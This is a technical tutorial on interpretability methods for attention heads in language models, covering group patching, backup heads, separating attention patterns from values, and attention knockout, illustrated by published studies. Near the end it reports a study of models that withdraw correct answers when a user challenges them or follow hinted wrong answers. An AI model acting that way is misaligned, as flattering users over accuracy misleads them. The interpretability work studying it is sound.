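Patching attention heads one at a time can show no effect even when a small set of heads carries most of the information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked language models to complete rhyming couplets. One prompt's first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the first line of the paired prompt ended in "fear". They patched activations from one prompt into the other, then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the donor prompt's word instead of the word in its own prompt.

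Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline token after it became effective at about the same point, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. The other models they tested, up to 70 billion parameters, did not show this clear handoff from the word to the newline. Even in Gemma-3-27B, patching any single head at the newline in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect.

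They then ranked the heads by their attention from the newline to the last word. The top three put 95% to 99% of their weight there. Patching the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30. Patching MLP outputs at the newline had no effect.

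A stricter version isolated the information the heads had read from the last word. Ma and Rui first ran the original prompt with only the last word's residual stream replaced, and saved the heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. With five heads, this changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the reference. The rate fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

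One likely reason for the null result is that each head competes with the others. If one head delivers "fear" while four still deliver "fright", the second line will probably keep rhyming with "fright". The measure may also contribute, because a count of completed rhymes can stay at zero until the shift is large enough to change a word. A logit difference might have registered smaller contributions from single heads.

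The percentages are rough because they come from five prompt pairs with 20 completions each. The 95% interval for the 63% reference runs from 48% to 78%, and the interval for the share recovered by the five heads extends past 100%. The experiment also doesn't show that all five heads are necessary. Ma and Rui added them in a fixed order, so the fourth and fifth might produce much of the effect without the first three. Leaving out one head at a time would test this. Attention weight is only a way to choose which heads to test, because a head can attend strongly to a word without copying anything relevant from it.

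The result suggests a possible explanation for other sweeps that found nothing. In the letter-counting study, for example, five heads that carry the information together could have produced the same null result. Researchers should test sets of heads before concluding that the information is spread across many.

### Redundancy and backup heads

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In parallel redundancy, several heads carry the same information independently. In serial redundancy, a later head changes its behaviour and takes over only when an earlier one fails. Parallel redundancy is fairly easy to handle by patching the heads at the same time, but serial redundancy is harder because the intervention itself changes which heads matter.

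GPT-2 Small has an example of the second kind. Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search with the name movers disabled, they found other heads that now affected the logits directly, and they labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two tended to copy the subject, which is the wrong answer.

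This compensation is called self-repair, or the hydra effect, a name from a 2023 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout caused it in GPT-2. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so a model that relies on one head for an important connection will sometimes lose that connection. Nanda notes that most modern language models train without dropout, but reports anecdotally that redundancy still seems to occur in them, to a lesser degree.

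A head that shows no effect when disabled may therefore still do important work in the intact model. Researchers can check in three ways:

- Disable the head, then repeat the sweep to see which heads have become more important.
- Disable the head together with its suspected backups.
- Measure only the head's direct effect on the logits, holding later heads at their original outputs so that they cannot compensate.

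The approximation error in attribution patching is sometimes useful here. Nanda observes that the compensation cancels the loss over a full patch but not at every intermediate point, so the gradient can give the original head a large score even when a real patch shows almost no effect.

### Restoring the context a head needs

A head may also need other clean information at the same position before its output has any effect. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, met this problem when studying how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. In a typical pair, the clean prompt compares 99 with 61, and the corrupted prompt compares 12 with 61. A successful patch makes the model answer 12 rather than 99, because it transfers the fact that the first number is larger. They therefore scored each patch by the logit of 12 minus that of 61.

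The model has to bring the first number to the position of the second before it can compare them. Hindupur and colleagues traced this step to head 14.14, which attends to the first number whatever its value. They note that a single head's output has almost no effect when written into a corrupted residual stream, so they paired each head's output with a co-patch that restored the clean residual stream from the previous layer at the same position. For two numbers they restored only the direction that encodes the second number, and for three numbers they restored the whole vector.

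The co-patch may recover some of the answer without the head, so they also ran it alone as a baseline. The head's contribution is the difference between the two results:

$$\text{contribution of } h = R(\text{head } h + \text{co-patch}) - R(\text{co-patch})$$

The head and the co-patch act like the two inputs of the AND circuit in the first section, so the result shows only that the head can change the answer when the rest of the position is already clean. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the components they found are sufficient, since the model might solve the task by another route if those components were removed.

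The co-patch isn't always necessary. The same study looked for the heads that bring the answer to the last token in the three-number task. It first restored the residual stream and narrowed the search to layer 20, where mean recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55. It then patched each head in that layer without a co-patch, using the whole attention layer as the reference.

### Control heads and control donors

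Changing several heads at once disturbs the model, so a large effect should be compared with a control, usually a random set of the same number of heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used this control in Gemma 2-2B, on a task where three arbitrary tokens follow a pattern such as ABA. Without examples, the model followed the pattern 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%, while copying in the outputs of random heads from outside the circuit left it below 1%. Random sets also had no effect in the Gemma rhyming study.

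Removing random heads can also lower accuracy, so a drop after removing chosen heads doesn't by itself show that they contribute to the task. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads that most resembled a group attending to the odd one out in a pattern, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads brought median accuracy below 50%, so the chosen heads mattered less than average. It makes sense to draw the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, because removing early heads may cause different damage from removing late ones.

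The donor prompt needs a control too. Ma and Rui replaced the residual stream at the last word with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and separately with zeros. Both replacements produced the target rhyme rarely, if at all, while the real donor produced it 96% of the time at its best layer on one prompt pair. The effect therefore depended on the rhyming word and not just on disturbing the model.

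Wessel used shuffled donors, which follow the same rule as the target prompt but share none of its tokens, to separate the rule from the words that illustrate it. Wessel took the outputs of the heads that seemed to carry the rule and patched them into prompts with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA patterns reached 83% with either a matched or a shuffled donor. The shuffled donor gave 69% of the matched effect in Gemma 2-2B and about half in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads' outputs in those two models probably also included something about the particular tokens.

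Choosing the best heads and measuring their effect on the same prompts overstates that effect, because some heads will rank highly by chance. Hindupur and colleagues ranked neurons on 128 examples and scored their interventions on 400 others, and the same split works for heads.

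## Separating where a head attends from what it copies

When patching a head's output gives high recovery, the head may have attended to a different token or copied different content from the same token. The next step depends on which happened. If the attention pattern changed, the cause is in the components that set the head's queries and keys. If the content changed, it is in the components that wrote to the attended token.

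### Reading an attention pattern

The quickest check is to plot the head's attention pattern. The TransformerLens notebook does this for the heads that most affect the logits in the John and Mary sentence. From the final "to", the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary". Their patterns look alike, but they have opposite effects on the logit of "Mary" because their OV circuits differ.

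A token can also have a high attention weight and contribute almost nothing, because its contribution is the weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.95 and another a weight of 0.05. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 10, their contributions have lengths of 0.095 and 0.5, so the token with the lower weight contributes about five times as much.

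This is common at the first token of a prompt. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to fetch still has to attend somewhere. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which every later position can see. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is often small, so the head writes little. The notebook adds a start-of-text marker to its prompts, although GPT-2 was not trained with one, because the model treats the first token oddly and the marker often makes the model's behaviour more stable. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to this marker and 0.1 to a name, its function may still be to transfer the name.

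An older dispute was about whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that changing the weights for one example at a time, in an otherwise frozen model, does not show that training could have produced a model with those weights. They also found that on some of the datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did about as well, so those datasets could not settle the dispute. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Circuit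 researchers usually ask a narrower question, how the output changes if the weights change and the values don't, which they can answer directly by patching.

### Five patches inside a head

When two runs have tokens that line up, we can copy activations from run 1 into run 2. The table shows the head's result at position $i$ in run 2 before the output projection. Superscripts mark the run that supplies each part, and $\sigma$ stands for scaling, masking and softmax.

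| Patch | Taken from run 1 | Head's result in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $q_i$ | $\sum_j \sigma(q_i^{(1)} \cdot k^{(2)})_j\, v_j^{(2)}$ |
| Key | every $k_j$ | $\sum_j \sigma(q_i^{(2)} \cdot k^{(1)})_j\, v_j^{(2)}$ |
| Pattern | every $A_{ij}$ | $\sum_j A_{ij}^{(1)} v_j^{(2)}$ |
| Value | every $v_j$ | $\sum_j A_{ij}^{(2)} v_j^{(1)}$ |
| Output | $r_i$ | $\sum_j A_{ij}^{(1)} v_j^{(1)}$ |

Patching the query and all the keys together reproduces run 1's scores, so it is equivalent to patching the pattern. Patching the pattern and all the values together is equivalent to patching the output. TransformerLens has a function that runs all five patches for every head, which takes 720 patched runs in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching can estimate the effects with less compute, provided the estimates for queries and keys include the softmax correction.

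The patches act at different positions. Queries, patterns and outputs belong to the position that attends, while keys and values belong to the position it attends to. Patching a value at S2 therefore changes what every later position reads from S2 through that head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* limits the change to one reading position by editing the head's result there:

$$r_i' = r_i + \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\,(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j)$$

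where $S$ is the set of source tokens under test. The library can also patch a single weight, for one pair of positions. Because the pattern comes after the softmax, the weights in that row then no longer add up to 1.

### Why the separate effects don't add up

Suppose a head reads from two tokens and each value is a single number. Run 1 has weights of (0.9, 0.1) and values of (4, 1), and run 2 has weights of (0.1, 0.9) and values of (2, 5). There are four possible combinations:

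| | Run 2's values (2, 5) | Run 1's values (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 2's weights (0.1, 0.9) | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Run 1's weights (0.9, 0.1) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Run 2's output is 4.7 without patching. Patching the pattern changes it by −2.4, and patching the values changes it by −3.4. If the effects were additive, patching both would change it by −5.8. The actual change is −1.0, a difference of 4.8.

To see where this comes from, write run 1's weights as $A_j^{(2)} + \Delta A_j$ and its values as $v_j^{(2)} + \Delta v_j$. Multiplying out gives

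$$r^{(1)} - r^{(2)} = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j^{(2)}}_{\text{pattern patch}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j^{(2)}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value patch}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In the example, the weights change by (0.8, −0.8) and the values by (2, −4), so the interaction is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−4) = 4.8. The interaction is positive because run 1 puts more weight on the token whose value is higher in that run and less on the token whose value is lower, and neither patch alone captures this.

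The effect of a pattern patch therefore depends on which values the pattern is combined with. Replacing run 2's attention weights with run 1's lowers the result by 2.4 if the values come from run 2 and raises it by 2.4 if they come from run 1. Averaging the two gives an effect of 0, even though the pattern matters in both cases. Reporting all four combinations is safer than dividing the effect between pattern and values.

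The interaction is zero if no token changes in both weight and value. Even then, recoveries measured at the logits may not add up exactly, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the head's output.

### Patterns and values in the indirect object task

TransformerLens compares pattern, value and output patches for every head in GPT-2 Small, using the pairs that differ only at S2. The important heads fall into three groups:

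| Heads | Where the output matters | Patch with an effect | Main attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | Pattern | The first mention of the subject, or the word after it |
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Value | S2 |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Pattern | The indirect object |

The notebook reports that the pattern and value effects add up to roughly the output effect, so the interaction is small. This is probably because few tokens change in both weight and value with this prompt pair. The late heads read names from the first clause, where every vector is the same in both runs, so only their attention patterns can change there. The middle heads attend to S2 in both runs, but the content there differs.

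These labels describe how a head behaves on a particular pair of prompts. Munigety's pairs changed the names and kept their order, so the name movers should attend to the same position in both runs and copy a different name from it. Patching their values should have a large effect and patching their patterns should have a small one, the reverse of the notebook's result. A head that appears to depend only on its pattern may still copy content that matters to the answer.

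The three groups suggest a circuit in which the early heads detect that a name is repeated, the middle heads send that information to the final token, and the late heads use it to avoid predicting that name. The notebook calls this a natural speculation. The patches support it, but they don't show that the middle heads' output changed the late heads' queries.

### When the pattern and the output point to different answers

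A recovery score can't distinguish a patch that transfers an attention target from one that transfers finished content if both lead to the same answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by using inputs for which the two patches should produce different answers. It studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times.

Wu and colleagues used small models that repeated a two-layer block six times. Each prompt listed the edges of a ten-node graph in which every node has one successor, then gave a start node and a number of steps. The model had to name the node at the end of the walk. They then froze the model and trained a linear map to edit the hidden state before a seventh pass through the block, so that this pass would advance the walk by exactly one more step.

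In run 1, the walk has reached node C, and the next edge leads to D. In run 2, the walk has reached A, and the next edge leads to B. Run 2's graph also contains an edge from C to E. A pattern patch from run 1 should make run 2 read the edge that starts at C in its own graph, which would change the answer from B to E. An output patch from run 1 should change the answer to D. Patching one head in the second layer gave E in 77.8% of cases with the pattern patch and D in 80.9% with the output patch.

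They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. It read ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and answered who would have the letter after eight steps. They patched 16 heads on the fourth loop in 256 pairs:

| Patch into run 2 | B (run 2's answer) | E (run 1's pattern in run 2's graph) | D (run 1's answer) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
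| Pattern | 37 | 182 | 0 | 37 |
| Values | 221 | 24 | 0 | 11 |
| Output | 5 | 7 | 240 | 4 |
| Pattern, 16 other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pattern from the wrong loop | 137 | 0 | 3 | 116 |

The pattern and the values interact, since the model never answers D when it receives only one of them but answers D in 240 cases when it receives both. Someone who had run only the two separate patches would have concluded that these heads couldn't transfer run 1's answer.

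The last row shows why it helps to predict a specific answer. A pattern from the wrong loop often changes the answer, but never to E. If only the drop in accuracy had been measured, this disruption would have looked like an effect of the heads' attention.

Wu and colleagues also tested how the trained map produces its effect. Ouro answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the 16 heads' attention patterns from the run with the map into the run without it gave 248 correct answers, while copying only their values gave none. The effect was weaker in the small models. Patching the second-layer patterns at the answer position raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while the map itself raised it to 99.7%. The map edits the hidden state at every token, so some of its effect probably reaches the answer in other ways.

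Wu and colleagues chose the heads because pattern patches worked well on separate examples, so the heads were not a random sample. They also chose three small models whose intermediate predictions sometimes advanced by one step and sometimes by two, and they tested only one trained copy of Ouro on this task. The results are good evidence that attention patterns can determine the next step, but they don't show how often this happens in looped models.

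### Separating the query from the key

A change in the attention pattern may come from the query, the keys or both. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* separates these causes in Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about pictures made of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. A typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs differ in both the picture and the question.

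For example, suppose the target picture shows a heart, a star, a circle and a plus, from left to right, and the question asks for the star. The source picture shows a circle, a plus, a heart and a star, and its question asks for the heart. At the word that names the shape, the query should encode the shape to find, and the image keys should encode the shape in each panel. The table shows which panel of the target picture the model should then read and the share of real test cases that matched this prediction.

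| Patch at the shape word | Shape sought | Layout searched | Panel read | Cases that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, 8 heads | Heart | Target | 1 | 81.0% |
| Image keys, 8 heads | Star | Source | 4 | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of both sets | Heart | Source | 3 | 95.0% |
| Image values, 16 heads | Star | Target | 2 (unchanged) | 95.4% |

To choose the heads, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs and ranked them by how much each patch favoured the predicted letter. It used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together, and 500 more to measure the results in the table.

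Queries and keys have an interaction term as well. Before scaling, the score for one token changes by

$$q^{(1)} \cdot k^{(1)} - q^{(2)} \cdot k^{(2)} = \Delta q \cdot k^{(2)} + q^{(2)} \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k$$

The last term appears only when both the query and the key change. In the example, panel 3 is the right match only for the source's question in the source's layout, so neither the query patch alone nor the key patch alone can select it.

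The value patch had almost no effect at the shape word, which the paper attributes to these heads copying only the location of the matching panel. The values at a given panel encode the same location in both pictures, so swapping them changes nothing. As in the indirect object task, a null result for a value patch may mean only that the content was the same in both runs.

At the colon just before the answer, replacing the values that one group of 16 heads reads from earlier tokens moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5% of cases. These heads copy the location that the earlier heads found. Another group of 32 heads then reads the letter from the picture. Patching their queries made the model read the source's panel in the target picture in 74.0% of cases. When these heads instead read the source's image values, the model gave the letter in the target's panel of the source picture in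 93.7% of cases. So the query determines which panel these heads read, and the values supply the letter.

The study also compared these 32 heads with an earlier ranking based on heads' attention patterns while a model described comic panels. Twenty-three of the 32 were in that ranking's top 100. But patching the queries of all 100 moved the answer in only 64.2% of cases, and patching their image values succeeded in 50.0%. Selecting by attention found many of the same heads, but patching found a smaller and more effective set. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier ranking came from describing comic panels, which requires more than reading a letter.

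### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 Small, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory because the model stores the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text.

A single head's keys are harder to patch because four heads share them. Overwriting a stored key changes all four heads' scores, so the effect could come from any of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* instead recomputes the chosen head's scores for the image tokens, using that head's own query and the source run's keys. The stored keys don't change, so the other three heads are unaffected. Editing one head's result with the value formula given earlier solves the same problem for values. Each head has its own queries and attention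 pattern, so these can be patched directly.

Patching a single head can also be too narrow. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve propositional logic problems, notes that the other heads in a group may do a similar job and maintain the original answer. It therefore patched the heads in each group both individually and together in Mistral-7B, which also has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values per layer.

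Patching a group shows that at least one of its heads matters, but not that all four do. The heads share keys but have different queries, so they may attend to different tokens. It makes sense to patch groups first and then test single heads within the groups that have an effect. Qwen3-VL-8B has a quarter as many groups (288) as heads, so the first sweep also takes less compute.

### Patching keys and values together along one route

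Sometimes the aim is to find out what one position passes to another, whichever head carries it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a transformer passes on the intermediate results that a textbook calculation would use. The model received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, in that order, and had to give the digit at that position:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

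For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for both $D = 0$ and $D = 1$. Three ten-layer models trained from different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that were not in the training data.

Results from linear probes suggested that the models follow the formula step by step. At the token for $D$, the probes predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A linear model given only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. However, probes could also predict the same quantities fairly well from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

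If the positions that produce the answer read the quotient from the token for $D$, changing $N$ there should change the answer. In every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that those positions read at the token for $D$ with ones from a donor prompt. They left that token's residual stream unchanged, so every other position read the original keys and values. Each donor prompt differed from the original in only one of the three numbers and had a different answer.

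| Number changed in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

So the answer positions get the digit position from this token, not a quotient that depends on $N$ and $B$. A probe can read the quotient at this token, but the model doesn't use it along this route. The model might still calculate something like the quotient at the answer positions, since Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three numbers.

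The transfer of $D$ is also spread over several layers. Patching only layer 1, chosen because blocking attention there did the most damage, gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average, ranging from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three models.

Patching keys and values together makes the null results for $N$ and $B$ stronger, because it covers changes in attention, changes in content and the interaction between them. Two separate patches could both have no effect and still miss the interaction. But the joint patch doesn't show whether the result for $D$ came from a change in how much the answer positions attended to each token or in what they read from the token for $D$. Patching the donor's keys with the original values, and then the donor's values with the original keys, would separate the two.

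## Blocking, reweighting and redirecting attention between tokens

Pattern patching replaces a head's whole attention pattern, but researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether the last token gets information directly from the subject of a sentence, and in which layers. They can answer it without a second prompt by editing only the attention from one position to chosen earlier positions. Each connection between two positions is called an attention edge.

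### Three ways to edit an edge

Attention knockout sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for the chosen pairs, just as the causal mask does for later tokens, so their weights become zero. Reweighting adds $\log \lambda$ to the score. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies the token's weight by $\lambda$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A $\lambda$ below 1 weakens attention between the pair, a $\lambda$ above 1 strengthens it, and $\lambda = 0$ is a knockout. Redirection overwrites the weights after the softmax, giving one token a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

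The table applies each edit to a head that gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Knockout of token 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting of token 1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Redirection to token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A knockout tests whether the model depends on an edge. Reweighting shows how the output varies with the amount of attention, and it can strengthen an edge that the model barely uses. Redirection tests whether changing where a head attends is enough to change the answer. If it is, the model should give a particular new answer, which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce.

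### Renormalisation

In the table, knocking out token 1 raises the weight on token 2 from 0.3 to 0.75, because softmax weights must add up to 1. The head stops reading token 1 and also reads 2.5 times as much from each of the other two tokens. A change in the output could come from either effect.

If the edited tokens have a combined weight of $a$, the new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\lambda A_{ij}}{1 - a + \lambda a} \ \text{(edited tokens)}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - a + \lambda a} \ \text{(other tokens)}$$

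So the final weight does not change by a factor of $\lambda$. For example, a token with a weight of 0.99 still has a weight of 0.91 after reweighting with $\lambda = 0.1$.

For a knockout, the change in the head's result is

$$r'_i - r_i = a\,(\bar{v}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{v}_{\text{blocked}})$$

where each $\bar{v}$ is the average value of a group of tokens, weighted by the original attention. The change is zero if both groups offer the same content, as in the earlier case of two mentions of one name.

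Blocking an attention sink can have the opposite problem. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to a name, blocking the first token raises the name's weight to 1.0. The output may change a lot even if the first token held nothing useful.

Another option is to set the weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged, which gives 0, 0.3 and 0.1 in the example. This removes only the blocked token's contribution, but the weights now add up to 0.4, which never happens in normal operation. Both methods have side effects, but if they give the same result, renormalisation probably didn't cause it.

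### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, using about 1,200 such sentences for each model, all of which it completed correctly.

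"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked the last position from attending to either the subject or the relation of a factual prompt. The block covered every head in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The paper moved this window through the network and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives critical information about the relation before critical information about the subject. This held regardless of which came first in the sentence.

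The knockout shows when the information moves but not what it is. Geva and colleagues therefore converted each attention layer's output at the last position into a prediction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one layer's top prediction was the model's final answer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation reduced it to 31.5%. They conclude that attention heads in the upper layers use the relation as a query to extract one fact from the information the model has assembled about the subject. The conversion is approximate, especially in early layers, so it is weaker evidence than the knockout.

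### Mamba and newer transformers

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, a family of language models that replace attention with a running state updated at each token. The effect of an earlier token $j$ on a later token $i$ can still be written as one number,

$$M_{ij} = Q_i\, H_{ij}\, K_j$$

where $Q_i$ and $K_j$ act like a query and a key, and $H_{ij}$ measures how much of the state survives between the two tokens. Setting $M_{ij}$ to zero blocks the connection. Mamba has no softmax here, so the other connections keep their strength and the renormalisation problem does not arise.

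The study used 672 facts that all the compared models completed correctly. In every model, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, so this part of the original result extends beyond transformers.

GPT-2 depended on the relation in its earliest layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers. Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families, showed the same early dependence as GPT-2. Knocking out the first token also had a strong effect on GPT-2 but not on the Mamba models. This fits the earlier point about attention sinks, since the Mamba models do not renormalise.

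When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading itself through this pathway in Mamba-1's last nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They leave the explanation to future work. The right answer was already the top prediction for every fact in the set, so an edit that simply made the model more confident would have the same effect. Testing facts the model gets wrong would help check this.

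Blocking only the third of the state's features that decay most slowly had about the same effect as blocking them all, while blocking only the third that decay fastest had almost no effect. This is largely expected, because a feature that fades within a few tokens cannot carry information about the subject very far.

### Option names and descriptions

Blocking different edges in the same layers controls for general damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used this design on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that classifies a text by choosing between options. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A marker token comes before each option, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker.

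When each name was moved onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description in 66.9% of 320 cases. This behavior is called the name shortcut.

They report testing ten kinds of edge, in sliding windows of four layers and in all 28 layers. They used two of the four sets of options to choose the layers and held out the other two for testing. The table gives the shortcut rate on the held-out sets, and accuracy with the original names on all 320 questions.

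| Edges blocked | Layers | Name shortcut | Accuracy, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own name | All | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its own description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text | 14–17 | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| Marker to other options | 14–17 | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
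| Description to its own name | All | 76.2% | 89.1% |

The model therefore takes the shortcut mainly by reading each name directly from the marker. As a control, blocking the text in the same layers had almost no effect, even though the text makes up 38.5% of the tokens, compared with 2.5% for one option's name and description together.

Part of the shift towards the right description may still come from renormalisation. One head in layer 16 gives 74.8% of the marker's attention to the option's name, so blocking the name there makes the weights on all other tokens, including the description, about four times as large. Zeroing the name's weight without renormalising the others would separate this effect from the effect of removing the name.

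Khan and colleagues also tested a version of Laya retrained with many of the names changed or moved, so that it had to rely on the descriptions. Its shortcut rate was only 11.2%. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate to 55.9%, and blocking it in all layers raised the rate to 68.8%. Training did not remove the connection, since the retrained model still uses the names, but the descriptions normally outweigh them.

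### Choosing the window

A window of layers can be too narrow because attention often carries the same information in several layers. In Laya, blocking attention from the marker to the name in layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut by 41.2 percentage points. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut by 50.7 points, and blocking it in all layers lowered the shortcut by 63.1 points. A sweep of single layers would have found the right region but underestimated how much the model depends on it.

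A wide window makes the location less precise and does more damage. A nine-layer window covers 19% of the layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 but 37.5% in the smallest Mamba models. Endy and colleagues found larger effects in their smallest models and recommend smaller windows for them. Comparing models by the share of layers blocked is fairer than blocking the same number in each.

Papers also differ in how they label a window of layers on a plot. Geva and colleagues use the window's middle layer, and Endy and colleagues use its first, so with nine-layer windows the same effect appears four layers earlier on Endy and colleagues' plots.

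Blocking attention to a stretch of text in every layer can amount to deleting the text. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, avoided this by blocking attention in only six layers, chosen in advance. They studied models that gave a correct answer and withdrew it after the user challenged it, and they blocked attention to the challenge and to a fixed reply after it. Withdrawals fell from 37% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2b. Blocking the same attention in six random layers had no effect.

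### Information that takes another route

A knockout blocks only the edges that the researcher chose. Suppose the last token can't attend to the subject in layers 20 to 28. It may already have received the subject's information before layer 20, or it may get it from a token in between that attended to the subject earlier. Extending the knockout to earlier layers closes the first route but not the second.

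Geva and colleagues call the first problem information leakage and say it is why they block several layers at once. A drop in probability is still good evidence that the direct edge matters. If the probability doesn't drop, this shows only that the model didn't need the edge, perhaps because the information took another route or because backup heads compensated.

In Laya, blocking attention from the markers to the text in all 28 encoder layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The model has to classify that text, so the information must have reached the markers another way. Other encoder tokens may have attended to the text and passed the information on, or the markers may have attended to the text in the two attention layers after the encoder. Removing those two layers without blocking attention lowered accuracy by less than one point, but removing them while also blocking attention in the encoder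 would be a better test.

The name shortcut, by contrast, seems to rely little on indirect routes. The all-layer test blocked only the direct edges from the markers to the names, so information about the names could still have reached the markers through other tokens. Yet the shortcut rate fell to 3.8% across the full sample. Blocking the descriptions from attending to the names did not reduce the shortcut, though on its own this would be weaker evidence because the direct route was still open.

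Researchers can also block every later token from attending to the source, which closes the routes through intermediate tokens inside the window. They then need a second experiment to find out which of those tokens mattered.

### Turning attention to a cue up or down

Gupta and colleagues used reweighting to study why models abandon correct answers when a cue in the prompt hints at a wrong one. A typical cue is "I think the answer is B" in a multiple-choice question. They added $\log \lambda$ to every attention score from a token after the cue to a token inside it, in all layers and heads.

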